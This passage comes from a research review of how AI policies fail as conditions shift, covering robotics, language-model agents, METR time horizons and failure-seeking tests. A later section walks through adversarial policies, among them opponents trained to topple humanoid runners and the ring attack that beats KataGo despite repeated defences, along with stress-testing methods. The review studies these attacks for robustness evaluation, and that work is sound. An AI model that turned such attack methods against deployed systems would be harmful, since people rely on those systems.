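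The residual correction did not change how much motor strength the robot could lose before failing. With a mild or near-limit loss, the robot stayed close to its normal gait with or without the correction, and beyond the limit it failed either way. The correction acts through the same weakened motors, so it can help the robot settle sooner but cannot supply force the motors no longer have. On a wheeled robot, the correction's advantage also shrank at the heaviest load because not enough control was available.

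Recovery time can make a small difference look like a collapse. When friction rose to 2.1 times its normal value, the policy with the residual regained half of its lost reward in 189 steps, while the frozen policy never did. Yet the frozen policy was still earning 93% of its normal reward, so it had little to regain.

Adaptation without such limits can hurt performance more than the change that prompted it. Under the same friction, a policy that kept learning earned a total reward of 9,470, while the frozen policy earned 17,233. The evidence from real hardware is weaker. On a robot arm with weakened motor commands, the residual reduced the average recovery time from 498 to 401 steps, but each condition had ten trials and the results varied widely, so the difference is about the size of its standard error.

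A broken sensor differs from a weak motor because the missing information may still be available elsewhere. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built from several networks, each given a different random subset of the sensor readings. When one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still choose sensible actions. The controller combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more weight to the more confident networks. After every step, it trains each network towards the combined choice.

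Lemmel and colleagues simulated a constant sensor offset, a dead sensor and slowly growing noise, and report that performance recovered to near its original level. Networks could not recover when all of them saw every reading, and hiding readings during training was not enough without continued learning. In this case, adaptation extends the range of conditions in which the controller works, as long as the sensors that still work carry enough information for the task.

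### Policies that retrain under each change

A gradual decline in performance means something different if researchers retrain the policy at every setting. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write programs that determine what a robot observes and what reward it receives. For two simulated robots, they used the best programs to train new policies under altered conditions.

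In one task, a four-legged robot must stay within an average of 10 centimetres of its starting point while withstanding sideways pushes of 150 to 400 newtons. Its success rate fell from 50.3% to 17.8% when Jaswal and colleagues doubled the force, and to 10.3% when they made the pushes more frequent. As with Grupen's retrained pursuers, the policies were trained on the altered task, so these figures measure how hard that task is after practice, not how a policy trained on normal pushes would cope with harder ones.

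Scores from retrained policies are still useful for comparison. If a frozen policy succeeded in 2% of rollouts under doubled pushes, the retrained policy's 17.8% would mean that about 16 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the stronger pushes. The remaining 32 points could come from the robot's physical limits, the 10-centimetre pass mark or too little training.

In the second task, a robot arm has to follow a target along a looping path with a radius of 10 centimetres, keeping its average error below 2 centimetres. At the original setting, the target moves slowly, at 0.35 radians per second, or 3.5 centimetres per second on a circle of that radius. A faster target lowered success only from 53.9% to 45.1%, while a larger path lowered it to 29.9%.

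These figures can also be used to estimate how much delay such a task tolerates. A policy that aims at the target's last observed position trails it by the target's speed multiplied by the delay. At 3.5 centimetres per second, the policy reaches the 2-centimetre allowance with a delay of about 0.57 seconds, and doubling the speed halves that delay. A policy that needs 0.2 seconds to compute each action would reach the allowance at 10 centimetres per second. If a policy makes no predictions, varying the target speed and varying the computing delay should therefore give the same limit on the product of the two. A policy that tolerates a larger product has learned to anticipate the target's motion, which is easier on a repeating path than against an opponent that can turn.

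### Training for a range of conditions

Domain randomization optimizes a policy's average performance over the varied conditions in which it trains, while robust training optimizes its worst-case performance within a chosen set of conditions. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) tests robust training in a game small enough to follow by hand.

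Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. If a fraction ρ of them take the risk, the team falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + σ)ρ, where σ is the shift parameter. If the team avoids the trap, more risk tends to bring a higher reward. When all four take the risk, the team avoids the trap 40% of the time under normal conditions (σ = 0) and never when σ reaches 0.4. The probability falls linearly between those values, without a cliff.

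Without robust training, the average return fell from 0.366 under normal conditions to 0.037 at σ = 0.4. Robust training makes the agents more pessimistic. It takes the gap between the best and worst outcomes that could follow an action, multiplies it by a fixed fraction called the training radius, and subtracts the result from the action's estimated value. With a radius of 0.2, a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise is valued at 0.2 instead of 0.4, so a safe alternative becomes more attractive. Teams trained this way averaged 0.338 under normal conditions and 0.254 at σ = 0.4.

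Robust training therefore lowered the average return by 0.028 under normal conditions and raised it by 0.217 under the large shift. On these figures, it is worth using if the large shift occurs more than about 11% of the time, or at almost any frequency if an opponent can cause the shift. The loss under normal conditions is uncertain because individual returns varied widely. It was nearly twice as large in a comparison with more test rounds and a radius of 0.3, where the normal return was 0.392 without robust training and 0.338 with it. Radii above 0.2 gave no clear further benefit at σ = 0.4.

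In a simplified version of the game, the safe choice always gives a reward of 0.25 and the gamble gives 0.4 − σ. With domain randomization, a team trains on values of σ spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The gamble then averages 0.3, so the team learns to gamble. A team that prepares for the worst value in that range expects only 0.2 from the gamble and plays safe. Gambling gives the higher reward while σ is below 0.15, but an opponent who controls σ would set it higher.

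Jayasinghe and colleagues compared several training methods on their four-legged robot. The table gives the total reward per rollout.

| Training | Motors at 76% strength | 15% more mass | 2.1 times the friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal physics only | 9,562 | 18,411 | 17,233 |
| Domain randomization | 9,578 | 14,204 | 7,562 |
| Against a disruptive adversary | 10,425 | 6,086 | 6,889 |
| PEARL | 18,260 | 19,282 | 17,593 |

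Domain randomization made no difference with weak motors and hurt performance in the other two tests. In the same study, it raised a two-legged robot's total reward under extra friction from 15,568 to 17,573. The effect may depend on how well the range of training conditions suits the robot. A policy that has to use one compromise gait for every condition can be mediocre in all of them.

PEARL also trains on varied physics, but it infers the current conditions from recent experience and adjusts its behaviour. With weak motors, it scored nearly twice as high as the policy trained under normal physics. The weakened motors were still strong enough for PEARL, so most of the other policy's drop in score came from the policy itself.

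### Which changes produce cliffs

The steepest losses in these experiments came from changes in geometry, such as a moved camera, a displaced object or an extra gate. One likely reason is that these changes corrupt the information a policy needs to correct its own mistakes. A robot with a heavier body moves too slowly at first, but its sensors still measure its speed accurately, so the policy can apply more force. After the camera moves, the policy misjudges where the object is, and each correction may steer the arm towards the wrong place.

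A comparison in LIBERO-Plus supports this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT uses a fixed camera and a wrist camera, which stays in the same position relative to the gripper. When testers moved the fixed camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. With a new background, the two versions scored 92.4% and 92.5%.

A competing explanation is that moving a camera by 75 degrees may be a far bigger disturbance than adding 15% to a robot's mass. A fair comparison would express each change as a fraction of the range that the best available policy can handle, then test the same policy on each type of change in small steps.

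Averaging over tasks can also hide cliffs. Suppose a policy performs each of ten tasks perfectly until the camera has turned by a certain angle, then fails completely. If that angle is 1 degree for the first task, 2 for the second and so on up to 10, average success falls steadily by 10 percentage points per degree, even though success on each task drops abruptly. Benchmarks that pool 40 tasks could hide cliffs in the same way, so testers need a separate curve for each task.

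Changes that are harmless alone may also cause failure when combined. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and consistently found that the second change removed a larger share of the successes when the first was already present. If each of two changes alone left a policy with 80% of its successes, both together would leave it with 64% if their effects were independent, and with less than 64% if they interacted as in this study. A threshold found by turning only the camera is therefore likely to be too high for a robot whose lighting and starting pose have also changed.

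## Experiments on language-model agents under growing task load

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and writes its next action, such as opening a particular door. Researchers can control how much the agent must keep track of as precisely as they can control a target's speed, and a simulator can check every step. This makes cliffs easier to study than in robots, but most of the experiments have the same weakness as the pursuit studies because they test widely spaced settings.

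### Agents that lose track of a simulated world

Song and Cai built three text-based simulations that record the true state of the world after every action. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. In GraphNav, it finds a route through doors that depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it runs a series of software tools, each of which needs results from earlier ones. The load consists of state size, which is the number of things the agent must track, and state dependency, which is the number of conditions that decide whether an action is allowed.

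At each step, the agent calls the language model three times. The first call uses a written summary of the world to choose an action, the second updates the summary, and the third checks the action for mistakes but cannot block it.

The main grid combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with four levels of dependency, and each of the 16 cells had 100 rollouts of up to 40 steps. Song and Cai count a drop in success rate between neighbouring cells as a cliff only if a statistical test rules out, at the 1% level, a true drop of less than 30 points. With 100 rollouts per cell, the observed drop has to be about 41 to 46 points to pass, depending on the success rates.

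Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved every StatefulPuzzle task at size 5 and none at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success fell as dependency rose. In GraphNav both kinds of load lowered success, and in ToolDAG extra dependencies already did so at size 5. A finer scan of state size, with dependency at its lowest level, gave these thresholds:

| Model | Threshold (state size) |
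|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

These thresholds don't support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, reached it later than both GPT-4o and the newer Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini also still succeeded about half the time near size 19 with the same three-call design, so Haiku's failures between sizes 14 and 19 reflect a policy limit rather than an impossible task.

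The written summary usually failed before the actions did. Song and Cai count the summary as failed at the first step where its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, falls below one half. In failed rollouts near the boundary, the summary failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases and after it in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps in every environment, for both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini.

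The agent's design partly explains this order. The call that chooses actions sees only the summary, so a wrong summary will eventually produce an invalid action. The finding is still informative because the model could also have chosen badly from a correct summary, but that was rarely the first error.

Within a rollout, the summary deteriorated gradually. Three steps before the first invalid action, its average agreement with the true state was 79% to 88%. Agreement then fell by 11 to 17 points per step, to between 37% and 46%. This is the expected pattern if each wrong entry makes the next one more likely.

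### How narrow the drop is

The main grid doubles the state size at each step, so it cannot show whether the drop is narrow. A smooth logistic curve with a threshold of 14 and a transition width of 7 would give success rates of 99.6% at size 5, 92% at size 10 and 2% at size 20. The fall from 10 to 20 would easily count as a cliff under the test, even though the transition width is half the threshold. If testers tried every whole number, the same curve would never fall by more than about 15 points per step, and it would not count as a cliff. Song and Cai use their finer scan to estimate thresholds but do not give transition widths.

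The choice of environment also favoured a positive result. Song and Cai ran pilots with ten rollouts per level and kept an environment for the confirmatory tests only if success fell steadily and both models showed a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. This selection matters less than it might seem, because the pilots varied dependency, while the clearest drop came from increasing state size. Success also fell to zero in ToolDAG, which had not qualified.

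Three of the four models date from 2024, and the fourth is small, so the thresholds are weak evidence about the most capable agents in use now. Song and Cai describe the thresholds as properties of the particular models and agent design.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple made an earlier and much more public claim of collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

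Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew larger, then fell to nearly zero at about 7 or 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models began to write less intermediate reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not change the size at which accuracy collapsed.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test design caused much of this. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test still counted not solving it as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long answers to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle ran into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before 9, which Lawsen attributes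 to models ending their answers before they reached the limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They note that most models already fail with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, and that the first wrong move in an 8-disk puzzle typically comes around move 40 of 255. This early error is good evidence that output length is not the main cause, since an answer that only stopped early would be correct up to that point.

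An independent replication supports parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still broke down at around 8 disks. On solvable river crossings, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor shift parameter for this puzzle, because a puzzle with more pairs can be easier.

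A constant risk of a fatal error on each move may be enough to explain the Hanoi collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so under the compounding formula, success would fall from 90% to 10% within four to five extra disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles, and the same risk per move would give about 3% at 9 disks. Shojaee and colleagues place its collapse at 9 disks, where about 25 attempts could easily produce no successes at that rate.

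*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. It fixes the puzzle at ten disks and asks for only the first c moves, with shuffled disk labels to rule out memorised answers. Accuracy still collapses as c grows, and the curve fits a model in which small random errors add up.

However, a constant risk of error per move cannot explain all the results. A first error around move 40 suggests a risk of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would fail a 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, more than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved puzzles of that size almost perfectly. Either the risk per move rises with the size of the puzzle, which would make the drop in success steeper, or the model had seen the short solutions in training.

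Shojaee and colleagues reject the version of the accumulation argument that blames randomness in how a model picks each token, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they made it always choose its most likely token. But a model without randomness can also accumulate errors. In one puzzle, Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, removing the randomness lowered R1's collapse threshold from 30 blocks to 4. Such a large shift on an unchanged puzzle means this threshold is a policy limit.

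### Newer models, with and without tools

Some of these limits are higher for later models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on its block-stacking tasks, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro performs well even on disguised versions.

Frontier models still fail on other tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems that hide a sequence of logical rules. The model receives the rules found so far and 32 new examples. It must work out how the known rules affect each example, cancel those effects and identify the next rule from 220 possibilities. Depth is the number of known rules. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts.

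| Depth | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 0/100 | 44/46 | 49/50 |

The results with code show that the problems are solvable at every depth tested. Koplow and colleagues tested no depths between 15 and 127, so it is unclear whether the models have a cliff without code. Opus's scores are consistent with a gradual decline. If each known rule carries the same risk of error and 60% of attempts succeed at depth 15, about 1% should succeed at depth 127, close to the 3% observed. Sol's perfect score at depth 15 hints at a steeper fall, but it is based on only ten attempts.

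The models needed to run their code as well as write it. In a follow-up with two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues let each model solve a step at depth 31 with code, left the working program in its context, and then removed its ability to run the program. On the next step, both models scored below 0.5%, even with three chances to revise. An agent that works reliably at depth 255 could therefore fail almost completely if the code-execution service went down, even if the problem stayed the same.

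### A much wider transition in METR's time horizons

In measurements on more realistic work, performance appears to decline more gradually. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models software and research tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so it is a threshold with human working time as the shift parameter.

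METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes on its original set of 170 tasks. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who needs 80% reliability can therefore use the model only for tasks less than a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

These two points imply a very wide transition. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, it would be 90% at about 7 minutes and 10% at more than 200 hours. The 200-hour figure is an extrapolation, since only 14 of the tasks had an estimated length of eight hours or more. But the decline is gradual even within the measured range. If the risk of error per minute of work were constant, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times the reported value.

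As in the robot-arm benchmarks, pooling different tasks probably accounts for much of the width, because a one-hour task can be harder for a model than a ten-hour one. METR's results are evidence against a general cliff as tasks get longer, but they cannot rule out cliffs in particular kinds of work.

The threshold is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. When METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new set and estimated the rest.

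### When the world does not wait

In all these experiments, the task does not change while the model generates text. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used three simple games that continue during generation: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. The game advances after a fixed number of generated tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. If it hasn't, it keeps moving in the same direction or, in the cooking game, stands idle. Allowing fewer tokens per game step has much the same effect as speeding up an opponent.

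Wen and colleagues varied time pressure and game difficulty separately, running each game 32 times per setting. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. It often carried out plans for a situation that had already changed. An agent that answered quickly coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Running a planner and a fast responder side by side scored 0.58 under the highest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games. The token allowance halves from one setting to the next, so these scores also don't determine the range of allowances over which performance drops.

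Training can remove much of the loss. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. A version trained on games that wait for the player lost at least 97% of its reward when its allowance fell from 400 to 50 tokens per step. They then added three changes to the training, one at a time. The table shows the share of the available reward earned on the kinds of Snake tasks used in training. Each figure is based on more than 2,000 rollouts.

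| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game runs in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Agent also sees new events while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure also rises gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The agent in the third row drops most steeply, losing 37 points when the allowance halves from 200 to 100 tokens. The agent in the fourth row loses only 4 points over the same change. Both started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps, so the drop came from how the agent had learned, and a better training schedule largely removed it. Part of the improvement was specific to the training tasks. On a Snake task the agent had never practised, the fully trained version still fell from 0.89 at 200 tokens to 0.73 at 100 and 0.60 at 50.

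## What trained opponents and failure-seeking tests find

In the experiments described so far, researchers varied speed, camera angle or task size in preset steps. Testers can instead use an algorithm that searches for whatever makes the policy fail. The algorithm may train an opponent that plays by the usual rules, or choose the starting positions and disturbances for each rollout. Both methods have found failures that ordinary tests missed, including some in a program far stronger than any human player.

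### Opponents that learn to beat one policy

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular policy, called the victim, fail. The attacker freezes the victim and trains only the opponent. The frozen victim is then part of the environment, so the attacker can treat the task as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, which gives an attacker a fixed target.

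The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

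In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of rollouts. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues tested why the adversary won by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it lost more often to the normal blocker, which now won 78% of rollouts. Since a runner with the same body could cross the line almost every time, the 86% loss rate came from the original runner's policy rather than its physical limits. The adversary won by putting unusual values into the runner's inputs.

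Unusual inputs alone did not have this effect. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of rollouts in the running game and in sumo wrestling, so a tester who tried a few strange opponents in these games would have found nothing wrong. In a penalty shoot-out, the same opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, and the tester would have had some warning.

The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle it, but the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of rollouts against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. Adversaries with four-legged bodies did much worse. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary can manipulate only 15 of the numbers the victim receives, instead of 24. A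 four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat the normal blocker. One retrained against both kept most of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate rose by 9 points to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but did so by lying flat and tripping the runner.

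### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Those humanoids were not very capable, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search, counted in "visits" per move, largely determines how well KataGo plays. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

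The first adversary trained for about 20 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This weakness depended on a detail of the scoring rules, although KataGo had trained under the same rules. After Wang and colleagues added a fixed restriction on when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

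A second adversary, trained against the restricted program, used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The method also worked against KataGo without the restriction:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
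| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move. Raising that to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points, and each move then takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Two other superhuman programs also had the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

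A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

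Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later versions of this defence and tried two others. The table gives the win rates of new attackers and, where reported, their training computation as a share of the victim's.

| Defence | Victim's visits | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
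| Same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Same, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% | |

The attacker in the first row found a new kind of mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo's developers added examples of it to the training data in February 2024, along with examples of a new ring attack. Another ring attack beat the May 2024 network.

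For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a victim against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new victim, and repeated this nine times. Each victim quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the final victim still lost 81% of games at 512 visits to an attacker that had never played against the earlier victims. When the victim searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of games, while the original ring attack had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at the same depth.

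The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to a ring attacker adapted to it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that those copies never create.

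In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders to resist them. This leaves some hope that a large enough collection of attacks would protect a Go program, but building that collection would take a lot of computation.

### Robustness against the attacker's budget

In all these contests, the new element was an opponent that had practised against its particular victim. The rules stayed the same, and the players gained no extra strength or speed. Because the failures occurred under normal conditions, a sweep of friction, motor power or board size could not have revealed them. Similarly, better-trained chasers cut the success rate of Xiao and Feroskhan's drone runner at equal speed.

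A more useful shift parameter here is the attacker's training budget. The success curve then shows how often the victim wins against attackers trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 GPU-days, and the threshold is the budget at which the attacker wins half the games. Tseng and colleagues plot attackers' win rates against training budget. A new attacker won over 60% of games against the final victim of the nine-round defence at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program. By this measure, the defence had not made the victim more robust at 256 visits, although it had at greater search depths.

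Unlike a speed limit, this threshold depends on the attack algorithm and on where training starts, and several of the Go attackers started from earlier successful ones. A better algorithm could beat the same victim with much less training. The budget also measures only the effort needed to discover a method. Once the ring attack was public, a strong human player could use it after reading some game records.

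Game theorists measure the same weakness without reference to a budget. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 points per game if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An opponent that moves at random gains nothing on average, so a test against it would not reveal the flaw.

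*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability, a measure of how well the best possible opponent does against an agent, because tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents that merely exploit those opponents' quirks. In small games a computer can calculate the best opponent exactly. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for simple forms of poker and small board games, and for larger games it trains a new attacker against each saved version of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar test to compare training methods and finds that a policy pretrained with a single-player method was easier to exploit than almost all policies trained with two-player methods.

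Other recent experiments show how the result changes with training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and attackers trained against frozen versions of that agent. In a small three-player game, the attackers' average gain fell to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced versions. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) comes closer to a budget curve by plotting a frozen strategy's score after each round in which the attacker revises its own strategy, and marking the worst round.

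Adversarial partners can expose similar weaknesses in cooperative tasks, but the search must exclude self-sabotage. A partner can always ruin the task by doing nothing, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that avoids such self-sabotage. In one task, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the partner this method found. The policy relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise.

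Training an attacker can take a lot of compute, and some methods avoid it. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of game situations that a trained policy handles badly, rather than for a single worst one.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a general framework for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because an aircraft will crash in simulation if the wind is strong enough, so finding that some disturbance causes a crash is rarely informative. At each step of a simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. It receives a high reward if the system fails and loses some reward for each unlikely disturbance.

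The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the failure with the smallest total penalty is also the most likely. Suppose a crash could result from either three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or one violent gust with a probability of 0.005 followed by two ordinary steps, each with a probability of 0.9. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001 and the second about 0.004, so the algorithm should report the second, which is about four times as likely.

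The method works without knowledge of the system's internals. Lee used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely sequences of events leading to near mid-air collisions. An extension runs two systems and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other. Engineers can use it to check whether a new version is worse than the old one. It also helps to separate policy limits from physical limits.

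Moss, Lee and colleagues report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) that adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline searches they tried. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to ships' systems. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses a related search to trace the failure boundary of a learned driving controller.

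Finding the most likely failure requires knowing how probable each disturbance is. Engineers can measure this for wind or sensor noise, but an opponent may choose a manoeuvre precisely because it has been rare. For tests against an opponent, it would make more sense to penalise a manoeuvre by what the opponent must give up to perform it, such as fuel or payload, than by how rare it has been.

### Importance sampling for a rare failure

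Finding a failure does not show how often failures happen. If a policy fails in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, a tester needs about 300,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 10 million rollouts, enough to observe about 100 failures.

Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur and then correcting for the excess. If p(x) is the natural probability of condition x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure under condition x counts as

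w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of rollouts. On average it equals the true rate, provided the test includes every condition in which failures can occur.

Suppose all the failures come from one group of difficult starting positions. These make up 1 in 10,000 natural starts, and the policy fails in 10% of rollouts that begin there, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester draws half of the test starts from this group and half from ordinary starts, so each failure in the difficult group has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 rollouts, about 500 begin in the difficult group and about 50 of those fail. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Reaching a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 1,900 rollouts, compared with 10 million when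 sampling natural starts.

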